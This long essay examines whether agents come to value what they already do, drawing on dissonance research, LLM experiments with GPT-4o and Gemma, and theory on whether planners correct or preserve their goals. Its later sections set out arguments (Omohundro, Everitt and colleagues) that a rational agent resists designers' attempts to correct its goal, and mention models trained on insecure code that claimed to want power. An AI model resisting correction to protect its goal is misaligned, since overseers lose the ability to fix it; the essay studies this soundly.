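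### Can a language model be motivated?

Howe and Carroll's models come closer to motivated reasoning, because training had rewarded the answers that they went on to defend. Whether their reasoning counts as "motivated" depends partly on whether the reasoner must feel a stake in the conclusion. Kunda defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and left open how the mind represents it. In some of her evidence, the people who answered as lawyers for the green car company had no client and stood to gain nothing, but their reasoning still shifted. So the pattern can occur in people who have little or no feeling about the conclusion.

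A better reason for doubt is that the models received no reward for their answers during the test, just as the overtrained rats received no food when they kept pressing the lever. Training may have left the models with a preference for immediate payoffs, or only with a habit of choosing them and the ability to write plausible reasons for any choice. The models cannot have memorised their replies to the constitution, because they first saw it after training, but a model with only a habit could also make up new reasons.

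The devaluation test from animal psychology could help here. Researchers could tell the model trained to prefer immediate payoffs that today's payment will be in a currency that has just become worthless. If the model still takes that payment and defends the choice, it is probably rationalising a habit. If it switches to the later payment but still bends the principles whenever the immediate one has value, its reasoning depends on what it stands to get, and "motivated" is a fair description whether or not the model feels anything. It is also uncertain whether motivation explains the flattering rates that language models gave for their own behaviour, since training could have produced those answers without giving the models any preference for looking good.

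## Testing whether goals change to fit what the agent already does

A purchaser could pass every test so far and still have acquired its goal after the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Suppose it tells the manager that it values long relationships with suppliers. Its orders fit that claim, familiarity influences its choices, and it estimates costs without bias. But it may have started renewing contracts only because nobody sent it other quotes, and come to value long relationships after years of having them. Its statement would be true now but would not explain why it started renewing.

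To check this, the manager could take new purchasers who have never dealt with supplier A or B, randomly assign half to work with each, and wait a year. All of them then see the same records on both suppliers and choose one for a new product. The groups were alike at the start, so if each will pay extra for its own supplier, the year's work has changed how they choose. Habit could produce the same choices, so the manager should also check whether the purchasers now pay extra for long relationships elsewhere, such as with delivery companies.

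### Why goals might follow actions

The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. It holds that people find it unpleasant to have acted against their own attitudes and, because they can't undo the action, they change the attitude. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe the classic experiment. Students did a very boring task, turning pegs on a board, and the experimenters then paid them to tell another student that it had been interesting. Those who got 1 dollar generally came to believe what they had said, but those who got 20 dollars did not. On Festinger's account, 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but 1 dollar was not, so the students who got 1 dollar were left uncomfortable.

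Daryl Bem explained the same result without appealing to discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would. Suppose a student starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they enjoyed the task. They would praise it for 1 dollar with probability 0.8 if they had enjoyed it and 0.4 if they had not. After praising it, they should put the chance that they enjoyed it at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. For 20 dollars, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, which gives only 51 per cent. If the experimenter had forced them to praise it, both probabilities would be 1, and their estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

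In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described motives that outlive their original purpose. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living, become a rich banker, and still long for the sea. Such a change in motive requires neither an inconsistency nor an inference. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, cite a similar example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People take up football for company or exercise, but once a game starts, they want to win. Trying to get the ball into the net can guide a player from moment to moment in a way that trying to be healthy cannot. But people may go on pursuing the concrete goal when it no longer serves the original one.

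These accounts don't explain why minds would work this way. Someone who wants a biscuit from the kitchen but walks into the living room should turn round, not decide that they never wanted a biscuit. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) uses a similar example to argue that changing our desires to fit our actions would be harmful if every action came from either good reasoning or a mistake. But instincts, habits and social norms also guide behaviour, and they often contain useful information that a person's reasoning lacks. An infant with no beliefs about heights may pull back from a ledge by instinct. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back but has learned something true.

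Cushman calls this a useful fiction. In Bem's account, people try to discover attitudes they already have, whereas in Cushman's they create new beliefs and desires. The purchaser's habit of renewing may reflect years in which the current supplier delivered on time and others did not. If it adopted the goal "I value reliability", it could apply that lesson to suppliers it has never used. But if the habit came from an order form that automatically filled in the old supplier's name, the new goal would extend an accidental habit to other decisions. Cushman claims only that the process is beneficial on average.

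Tsvi BT, in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, applies a similar idea to many human values. He suggests that people infer what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by behaving as they did, then adopt that as a goal. They then pursue it more deliberately, which gives them new behaviour to interpret. For example, evolution could not have programmed "avoid death" into a newborn directly, but it could have given the child an aversion to pain, illness and isolation, from which the child later infers a goal of staying alive.

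Tsvi BT admits that the hypothesis is hard to test. Adults' fear of snakes, for example, might come from infants' special interest in them, which a child later interprets as a sign of danger. But the child could equally have concluded that snakes are good to eat. Until somebody specifies how people choose among interpretations, the hypothesis fits almost any outcome. He also mentions evidence that doing a good deed sometimes makes people feel free to behave worse afterward, which is the opposite of adopting the goal behind the deed.

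In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo gives identity the main role. People act to maintain descriptions of themselves, such as "I'm successful" or "I'm a good person", much as a thermostat maintains a temperature. They choose goals that fit these descriptions and avoid evidence against them. When a reader asked where identities come from, the reply was that new ones have to fit earlier ones, and the earliest grew out of whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. On this view, a purchaser that sees itself as a loyal partner might readily change its goals as long as it could still call itself loyal.

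The most radical proposal is that long-term planning is a collection of socially learned behaviours. On this view, a school leaver compares universities because people like them do so at that age, and later describes this as planning a career. Feedback on such decisions arrives years later, too late to teach anyone which steps worked. People instead copy behaviours that spread because those who practised them did well. The behaviours therefore look goal-directed even if nobody copying them has worked out the consequences.

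Delayed feedback is a weaker argument than it may seem, because a planner can predict a consequence without having experienced it. Someone who hears that a cake takes a week to arrive can order one a week before a party, even if they have never ordered a cake before. They learned the delivery time from other people, but combining it with the date of the party is planning. A person can also learn how to plan from others and then actually plan. We should judge an agent's claim to be a planner by whether its choices now depend on the consequences it predicts, wherever it learned to make those choices.

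### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Under all of these accounts, a purchaser might come to value what it has been doing. The accounts differ on when this should happen and what the purchaser should do next.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Dissonance | The change disappears if people can blame their discomfort on something else |
| Self-perception | People with no clear attitude beforehand change most, and need feel no discomfort |
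| Motives that outlive their purpose | The motive persists after its purpose has gone, even if nothing was inconsistent |
| Cushman's useful fiction | On average, the new goal improves later decisions |
| Imputed goals | People pursue the goal by new means and further than the old behaviour went |
| Identity control | People change goals to protect a description of themselves |
| Socially learned planning | People plan where they have seen others plan, and fail to in equally simple cases where they have not |

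Some of these predictions differ only in emphasis. For example, another rival to the imputed-goal hypothesis is that the person is merely signalling. Someone who only wants to appear generous should give less when nobody is watching, while someone who has adopted generosity as a goal should keep giving. But Tsvi BT points out that the first person may keep giving too, in case somebody finds out.

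*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the older theories overlap. It turns each of three theories into a sequence of questions for simulated people run by a language model. The theories are Festinger's, Bem's and Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance, which restricts it to threats to a person's self-image. A simulated person following Festinger's theory, for example, listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts and chose a way to resolve them. All three versions reproduced the results of three classic experiments, including the one with the boring pegs.

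That is weak evidence for any of the theories, because the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects appeared reliably. In early runs, for example, everyone began in the same café, which upset some of the characters before the experiment had started. The work does show that experimenters cannot choose between the theories just by reproducing the classic results.

### Writing against one's own view

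In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper published a test that better distinguished dissonance theory from Bem's theory. They gave students a dummy pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Dissonance theory predicts this result, but Bem's theory gives no reason to expect it.

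The pill experiment, however, relied on a method that has since been questioned. Experimenters usually ask people to write in favour of something they oppose, reminding one group that taking part is voluntary and simply telling the other to write. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in the group with a choice, because its members cannot tell themselves they had to write the essay. Bem's theory predicts the same, because an essay written under orders is weak evidence of its author's attitude.

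Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only 10 students in each condition and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, a very large effect for social psychology. The typical effect was 0.81 in one later review of such experiments and 0.51 in another.

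The replication found no significant difference in attitude change between people with a choice and people without one. But people who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. Willem Sleegers, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the second result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

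The result is also consistent with other explanations. People who have to find arguments for a position may convince themselves, as Little and Nunnari's participants may have done when they argued for an assigned side. The people who received instructions may also have felt free to refuse, because they had volunteered for the study. Either way, the result leaves much less reason to think that people must feel responsible for an action before it changes their attitudes. A manager who orders a purchaser to write a defence of last year's renewals may therefore make it keener on renewing, whether or not it could refuse.

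Effort can also make people value what they worked for. Selinger and Tapp describe an experiment in which Aronson and Judson Mills put students through either a mild or a severe initiation to join a club that turned out to be dull. Those who went through the severe one liked the club more. Festinger would say they were justifying the effort to themselves, while Bem would say they inferred that they liked the club from how much they had put up with to join it.

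### An artefact that looks like a change of preference

Another long-used method seemed to show that choosing something makes people like it more, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that many of the results would occur even if nobody changed their mind. In 1956 Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, had people rate household objects, choose between two they had rated similarly, and then rate everything again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen object and fell for the rejected one. Dozens of similar experiments followed.

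Suppose people give a toaster and a hairdryer the same rating, 6 out of 10. In fact each person likes one of the two better by 2 points, but their ratings were too rough to show it. When they choose, 80 per cent take the one they really prefer. If they later rate both accurately, the average gap in favour of the chosen object is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points.

The gap rose from zero before the choice to 1.2 points after it, although no preference changed. The choice only gave the experimenter information that the first ratings did not capture.

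Some experimenters tried to control for other influences by giving a comparison group one of the two objects at random, which doesn't help because a random gift carries no information about what its owner prefers. Chen and Risen instead had the comparison group rate everything twice and only then choose. This group's choices reveal just as much about their preferences, but cannot have affected ratings they had already given. The table shows how much higher, on average, people rated the object they chose or received than the other object in the second rating.

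| Order of events | If no preference changes | If choosing adds half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, choose, rate | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Rate, rate, choose | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rate, receive one at random, rate | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the top row with the middle row gives the right answer in both columns, while comparing it with the bottom row would suggest an effect of 1.2 points where there is none. When Chen and Risen ran the experiment with the control in the middle row, the people who chose before the second ranking showed only a slightly larger shift, which was weak support for dissonance.

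Selinger and Tapp proved that experimenters can also remove the artefact without a comparison group, by having everyone choose between the same two objects regardless of their ratings. For example, suppose people really like the toaster 2 points more, but each of their ratings shows a gap of either 0 or 4, with equal chance. If someone's first rating shows 0, their second will show 2 on average, so the gap moves towards the chosen object by 1.2 points on average, as before. If their first rating shows 4, their second will also show 2 on average, so the gap moves away from the chosen object by the same amount. These shifts cancel when averaged over everyone. The older experiments kept only people of the first kind, because they picked objects that each person had placed close together. Choosing the pair of positions at random for each person also removes the artefact.

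Even with these controls, Selinger and Tapp themselves doubt that any experiment of this type can measure dissonance correctly. For instance, people who rate objects twice in a row may just repeat their first answers, while those who choose in between may think again and rate more accurately. The second group would then show a larger gap even though their preferences hadn't changed.

The flaw was discovered in a version of the test for monkeys. Suppose a monkey picks a red sweet over a blue one, and then chooses between blue and green. If it ranks the three colours in a fixed order, its first choice leaves three possible orders: red, blue, green; red, green, blue; or green, red, blue. Green ranks above blue in two of the three. If all the orders were equally likely to begin with, the monkey should pick green two-thirds of the time, even though rejecting blue has not made it like blue any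 less. Cushman cites free-choice studies of monkeys, and of people who could not remember what they had chosen, as evidence that rationalisation is widespread. Both came out before Chen and Risen's critique, so they need the same scrutiny.

### Choices that people only think they made

Experimenters can avoid the artefact by deciding what a person "chose". Cushman describes a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who tricked people into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants' preferences then shifted towards the destination they thought they had chosen. The supposed choice could not have revealed an existing preference, because the participants had never made it.

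Johansson, Hall and colleagues later extended their experiments with swapped photographs by asking people to choose between the same pairs of faces again. People tended to favour the face they had originally rejected but had been led to believe they had picked. The artefact would bias the results in the opposite direction. A person's real first choice is evidence that they preferred that face, so someone with fixed preferences should mostly choose it again.

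These studies are the best evidence that what people believe they have done can change what they want, but they do not establish why. Someone who hears that they chose Greece may feel a need to justify the choice, or may reasonably conclude that some part of them must have liked Greece. People who explained why they preferred a face may also have talked themselves into liking it. And a slight change in how someone feels about a face or a holiday is very different from a change in what they are trying to achieve in life or at work.

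People can also stick to a goal without coming to value it more. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to keep their goal, although they had not yet invested anything in it. In another study, people working towards a goal increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

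Holton and colleagues argue that such stubbornness is often sensible because it saves the effort of constantly reconsidering, protects long-term plans from passing temptations, and lets other people rely on one's plans. So a purchaser's failure to switch is not enough to show the manager that its goal has changed, since it may just have stopped reading rival quotes. If it switches as soon as somebody shows it a better quote, then its attention had narrowed and its goal probably never changed.

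### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the essay experiments for language models in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay on the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it to evaluate Putin's leadership and impact on Russia, and told it to ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge. It still rated him more favourably after writing a positive essay and less favourably after writing a negative one.

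A second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told the model it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which to write. The table shows how far its ratings shifted compared with the neutral essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

| | After a positive essay | After a negative essay |
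|---|---|---|
| Model received an order | +0.95 | −0.81 |
| Model received a "choice" | +1.24 | −1.09 |

Praise for Putin earlier in a conversation might make more praise likely later. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain the shifts in the top row, but argue that it cannot explain why "choice" made the shifts larger. They conclude that the model has an analogue of a human self. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not account for the effect.

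In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply that everything a model writes depends on its context, so the influence of context is not just one hypothesis among others. The offer of a choice is part of that context, and small changes in wording can have large and strange effects on a model's output. Cummins and colleagues also found that a positive or negative essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. If that finding holds, the shift does not require the model to treat the essay as its own action. *Reply to Cummins et al.*, by Lehr and colleagues, says that new data contradict this criticism and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

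The human replication makes the effect of choice harder to interpret. GPT-4o showed the effect that textbooks describe in people, but the replication, with nearly 5,000 people, did not find it. From training on decades of psychology, GPT-4o may have learned that people who choose to write an essay change their minds more, and continued the conversation accordingly. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by checking whether the model shows effects that occur in people but are rarely written about, or well-known effects that don't occur in people.

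The shift also doesn't appear in all models. Matyas and colleagues included simulated people that ran on Google's Gemma 2 alone, with no theory built in, and these didn't change their attitudes in any of the experiments. Gemma was playing characters in a story, while GPT-4o was answering as itself, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that having earlier text in context does not automatically change a model's attitudes.

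### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

A cleaner test keeps the earlier text the same and changes only who wrote it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. Sometimes the model could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer.

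| Version of the experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model kept its answer much more often when that answer was visible, but only if it appeared to be the model's own. To test whether text in the conversation simply outweighs knowledge from training, the researchers used the invented cities, for which all the relevant information was in the conversation. The effect remained. They also checked whether the model was blindly copying by asking which of two numbers was even and sometimes replacing its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time and its real ones 8.8 per cent of the time. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own visible answers.

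Seeing its own answer again gives a model very little new information, because it could work out the answer again from the same knowledge. If anything, the answer of a different model of similar size should count for more. So the preference for its own answer looks like a push towards consistency, which is how Kumaran and colleagues interpret it. Training may have produced this push without anything like a self being involved, since assistants in training conversations presumably seldom reverse themselves unless somebody objects.

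When an adviser did disagree, the models lowered their confidence too much. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to about 63 per cent (from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 7). When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers.

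A manager who wants a purchaser's honest opinion of an old order should therefore present the order as somebody else's and keep their own opinion to themselves. However, these experiments concerned beliefs about latitudes. They did not measure whether a model that had chosen an aim would come to value it because the aim was its own.

### Change in a conversation and change in training

GPT-4o's opinion of Putin changed only within the conversation. The model's parameters stayed the same, so a new conversation would have started with its original opinion. A person who talks themselves into liking something can't be reset this way. For a purchaser built on a language model, the simplest check is to ask the same question in a new conversation without its past orders. If its preference for the current supplier disappears, the preference depended on the record of those orders. Such a preference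 may still matter, because a purchaser that keeps notes will read them again later. An agent on a long task may also drift from its assigned goal as its context fills up with its own actions.

Training changes a model's parameters, so a goal acquired through training would persist in every later conversation. The experiments with essays and latitudes provide no evidence about goals acquired this way. The models trained to write insecure code are more relevant, because they sometimes claimed to want power, which nobody had taught them to say. That looks a little like inferring a goal from one's own behavior, but those models contradicted themselves so often that it is hard to conclude that they adopted any goal.

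Developers could test this directly with three copies of the purchaser. They would leave the first alone, train the second on many renewals, and train the third on the same renewals and explanations such as "I value long relationships". All three would then choose delivery companies or cleaning contractors without seeing past orders. If the second copy pays more than the first for long relationships, it has formed a general goal from a narrow behaviour, much as Cushman and Tsvi BT think people do. If only the third copy does so, the goal came from the explanations. Developers who regularly retrain a purchaser on its own orders and explanations could also keep an early copy, so that they can check whether its goals have changed.

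## What theory says about correcting a goal by reflection

Developers can use an early copy of a purchaser to tell that its goal has changed, but not whether it could have corrected the goal by itself. A purchaser that plans seems well placed to do so because it can predict the effects of its own faults, but it has to judge those effects by some goal, which may be the faulty one.

### Why a planner would repair itself

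According to *P₂B*, most good plans include steps that make later planning better. Its argument that planning is self-correcting can be set out as four steps:

1. A planner has a goal, and it chooses actions by how well their predicted consequences serve that goal.
2. It will usually serve the goal better if it has a more accurate picture of the world, more options and more efficient methods.
3. It can notice some of its faults in these respects and do something about them.
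4. It will therefore repair a fault when it predicts that the repair is worth the cost.

The essay gives the example of someone who looks up from their phone while walking through a building. They learn where the door handle is, so a moment later they can plan better than they could while looking at the phone.

The second step is true of almost any goal, but the third is less certain because some faults hide the evidence that would reveal them. If the purchaser's software drops newcomers' quotes, the purchaser sees no cheap offers and has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

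When a planner does have the evidence, the argument applies to some of its goals as well as its methods. Suppose the purchaser adopted the goal "keep the current supplier" when 30 per cent of new suppliers were unreliable. Switching saved 10 dollars if the new supplier was reliable and cost 50 if it was not, so switching lost 8 dollars on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8). If only 5 per cent of new suppliers are unreliable now, switching gains 7 dollars on average. A purchaser that wants cheap, usable parts and keeps its figures up to date will drop the old goal.

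This works only if the purchaser still treats keeping its supplier as a means to something else. *P₂B* acknowledges that agents often come to pursue useful things, such as money, as ends in themselves. Once the purchaser treats keeping its supplier that way, news about newcomers' reliability gives it no reason to change.

The essay lists inaccurate models, too few options and wasted effort among the ways planning can fail, but it does not include having the wrong goal. It also counts protection against "value drift" as an improvement, so its argument gives a planner a reason to defend its final goal, whatever that goal is.

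### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions (numerical scores for how desirable each outcome is) from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it should want to burn them. The agent refuses because accepting would lead its future self to burn books, which is a terrible outcome by the standard it has now.

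The same reasoning applies when the new goal is better. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Similarly, a purchaser whose final goal is continuity may see that a goal of low prices would save the company money, but it would reject that goal because it would also foresee changing suppliers more often.

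Philosophers call a goal convergent if it is useful for a very wide range of other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving one's final goal as a commonly suggested example, alongside staying alive and gaining resources.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents this argument applies to. They imagined a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can replace its goal of winning with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games now and would win 10 per cent if it stopped caring. Three kinds of agent would value the change differently:

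| Agent | How it judges the future | Score per game if it keeps its goal | Score per game if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant one is indifferent and may make it by accident, and the realistic one refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. They showed that if the realistic agent starts out acting optimally, any change it makes to itself leaves its actions just as good by its original goal.

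They point out that this is a problem if the original goal was wrong, because a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If designers intend its goal to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. An agent can avoid this problem if its fixed goal is to do what its designers want and it has to find out what that is. Learning then changes its beliefs about what they want without changing its goal, so it has no reason to resist, but someone must first have given it that goal.

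But an agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. Omohundro says that an agent might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage, or add a desire for revenge so that others will be afraid to harm it. The paperclip machine might also switch to preserving ecosystems if a more powerful machine that could read its code threatened it. In each case the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goal, so this kind of change doesn't help if the present goal is the problem.

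Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation altogether. They say that giving up a goal never makes an agent fail to take the means to a goal it still has. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed, and by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it.

A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted one of the paper's examples in reply. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

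Another commenter put the disagreement into symbols. If V₀ is the agent's goal at the start, Vₜ its goal at time t and sₜ the state of the world at that time, an agent might try to maximise either of these expected totals:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

An agent of the first kind protects its goal, while one of the second kind would replace its goal with one that is very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess player does. Southan denies that the paper is about hedonistic agents or predicts that agents will change their goals, and claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid them to. The critic seems right about anyone who, like Marian, wants the wall to end up blue. But even if Southan and colleagues are correct that an agent may drop its goal, that does not give the agent a reason to adopt a better one.

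### When the goals conflict

All of this assumes that the planner has one goal. A reader of *P₂B* objected that its maxim treats "your goal" as already well defined. The reader gave the example of an agent that contains two subagents with different goals, which could make trades that benefit both.

Suppose one part of the purchaser wants low prices and another wants continuity. They might agree to switch suppliers for packaging, where the savings are large and relationships matter little, but keep the supplier for custom castings. Each part then gets more of what it wants than if they had fought over every contract. The essay's defender replied that such a trade is self-improvement if it furthers "my goal", and that otherwise a planner doesn't need to make it. That doesn't settle whose goal counts as "mine". If several trades would benefit both parts, one may favour price and another continuity,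 and the maxim gives no reason to prefer either.

Reflection can at least reveal that goals conflict. Suppose the purchaser prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to move to a supplier it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A, losing 3 dollars for nothing. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to look for weaknesses like this and remove them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) allows exceptions to this pressure towards rationality when others would treat a rational agent worse, or when the agent's goals include being irrational.

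The purchaser can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its favourite will be A, B or C depending on which it reverses. Consistency requires a change but doesn't determine which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* makes the related point that what is coherent for someone to do can differ from what they ought to do.

Some philosophers give reasoning a larger role. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* mentions the view of Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Someone who wants "a good career", for example, has to work out what would count as one before planning for it. People clearly do reason like this, but the four-step argument doesn't require a planner to do so.

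### The cost of thinking

A real planner also has to decide how much reflection is worth doing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised economists for assuming that a person has extensive knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best available option. His alternative, which he later called satisficing, was to set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to accept the first offer of at least 15,000 dollars. Offers often come one at a time, and a seller who turns one down may not get a better one. If offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars arrive together, the seller should take the higher one.

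A rule like this can be the best policy once we count the cost of searching. Suppose quotes for a part are equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 110 dollars, and each new quote costs the purchaser 50 cents' worth of time. If the purchaser's best quote so far is 96 dollars, the next has a 30 per cent chance of being lower, by 3 dollars on average. The expected saving is 90 cents, so it should keep looking. At 94 dollars the expected saving is only 40 cents, so it should stop. The best rule is to accept the first quote below about 94.50 dollars.

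Lieder (2020) applies the same idea to thinking in general. On this definition, people are rational if their ways of reasoning make the best possible use of limited time and computation, even if the results are sometimes biased. Researchers call this resource rationality (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Resource-rational analysis*).

The agent does not have to do this calculation itself. If it had to work out how long to think before it started thinking, it would also have to decide how long to spend on that calculation. Evolution or experience can supply a rule that works well enough. But the agent may keep using the rule after conditions have changed, as happens with habits.

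So a bounded planner should leave some of its faults alone, because finding them would cost more than fixing them would save. But a biased goal can distort the decision about which faults to look for. In the 200 earlier renewals where the newcomer was 10 dollars cheaper, the purchaser kept its supplier 80 times, at a total cost of 800 dollars. An audit that would have prevented this for 500 dollars looks worthwhile to the company. But if the purchaser values keeping its supplier at 7.60 dollars per renewal, as the logistic model estimated, it thinks it lost only 2.40 dollars each time, or 192 dollars in all, so by its own standard it should refuse the audit.

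### Planning around a habit

A planner can also treat its habits as facts to plan around. Suppose the purchaser can take charge of either packaging or castings. The right choice is to switch suppliers in packaging and to renew in castings. In both jobs, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A planner that assumes it will always choose correctly rates the two jobs equally. But if habit makes the purchaser renew 30 per cent of the time regardless of its plans, the expected value of packaging is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while that of castings is still 1. A planner that knows about the habit will choose castings.

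People seem to take their own habits into account when they plan. In one experiment, players of a reward game could periodically decide which of two options would pay out more often. Both settings were equally good for a planner that ignored its own habits, but players tended to give the higher chance of a reward to the option that past rewards had already inclined them to choose.

This is a sensible use of self-knowledge, but it leaves the habit in place. If the purchaser always chooses work where renewing is the right answer, it will get better results but never learn to switch.

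### More reasons from the same source

Suppose the purchaser has time to reflect and sincerely wants to know whether its supplier deserves special treatment. It asks how much keeping the supplier is worth, apart from any difference in price. The true answer is 0 dollars. Each consideration it thinks of gives an estimate, but good experiences with the supplier come to mind more easily than bad ones, so the estimates are on average 2 dollars too high. They vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 4 dollars.

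After n independent considerations, the purchaser averages its estimates. If it doesn't know about the bias, it will calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval of

average ± 1.96 × 4 / √n

This table shows the interval when the average equals its expected value of 2 dollars, and how often the interval would contain the true value if the purchaser repeated the whole exercise many times.

| Considerations | Interval, in dollars | How often it contains the truth |
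|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.84 to 9.84 | 92% |
| 4 | −1.92 to 5.92 | 83% |
| 16 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 48% |
| 64 | 1.02 to 2.98 | 2% |

After weighing one consideration, the purchaser knows very little, and its interval is appropriately wide. After sixteen, the interval excludes the truth, and the purchaser can say that it has thought carefully and found its loyalty justified. More thinking reduces random error, so its estimate is closer to the truth on average. But the estimate settles at 2 dollars instead of 0, and the purchaser becomes much more confident than it should be.

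A purchaser that suspects it is biased could widen its interval to allow for this. If it thinks a typical size for the bias is 2 dollars but doesn't know the direction, its interval after sixteen considerations should run from about −2.4 to 6.4 dollars. That interval includes the true value, but the purchaser is no closer to finding it because it doesn't know how much bias to subtract.

To correct the estimate, the agent needs a source whose errors are independent of its own. An auditor who remembers the same good experiences will also arrive at about 2 dollars, and their agreement will make both more confident. An unbiased auditor will arrive at about 0, but if each has only sixteen considerations, the interval for the difference between their averages runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 dollars, so the disagreement could be due to chance. With sixty-four each, the interval runs from about 0.6 to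 3.4, which shows that at least one of them is biased. To find out which, the company could switch suppliers for some randomly chosen contracts and record what happens.

No trial can measure the "true value" like this for a final goal. If the purchaser wants continuity for its own sake, records of late deliveries do not show that it is mistaken. Somebody first has to define a mistake, such as wanting something that the purchaser would stop wanting if it had better information, and then test for it.

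### Goals that change as the agent learns

In the goal-preservation argument, beliefs and goals are separate parts of an agent, so the agent can learn about the world while its goal stays fixed. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that it is no harder to build an intelligent agent with one goal than with another, apart from the difficulty of achieving the goal itself. The opposite view is that all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the same goals. The obliqueness thesis, which contradicts both views, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that change through learning and goals that stay fixed.

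Its proponents draw on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of simple programs buy and sell bets on each statement, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. For example, the price of a bet that a distant digit of π is even might start near 50 per cent, then go to 0 or 100 once the prover has calculated the digit.

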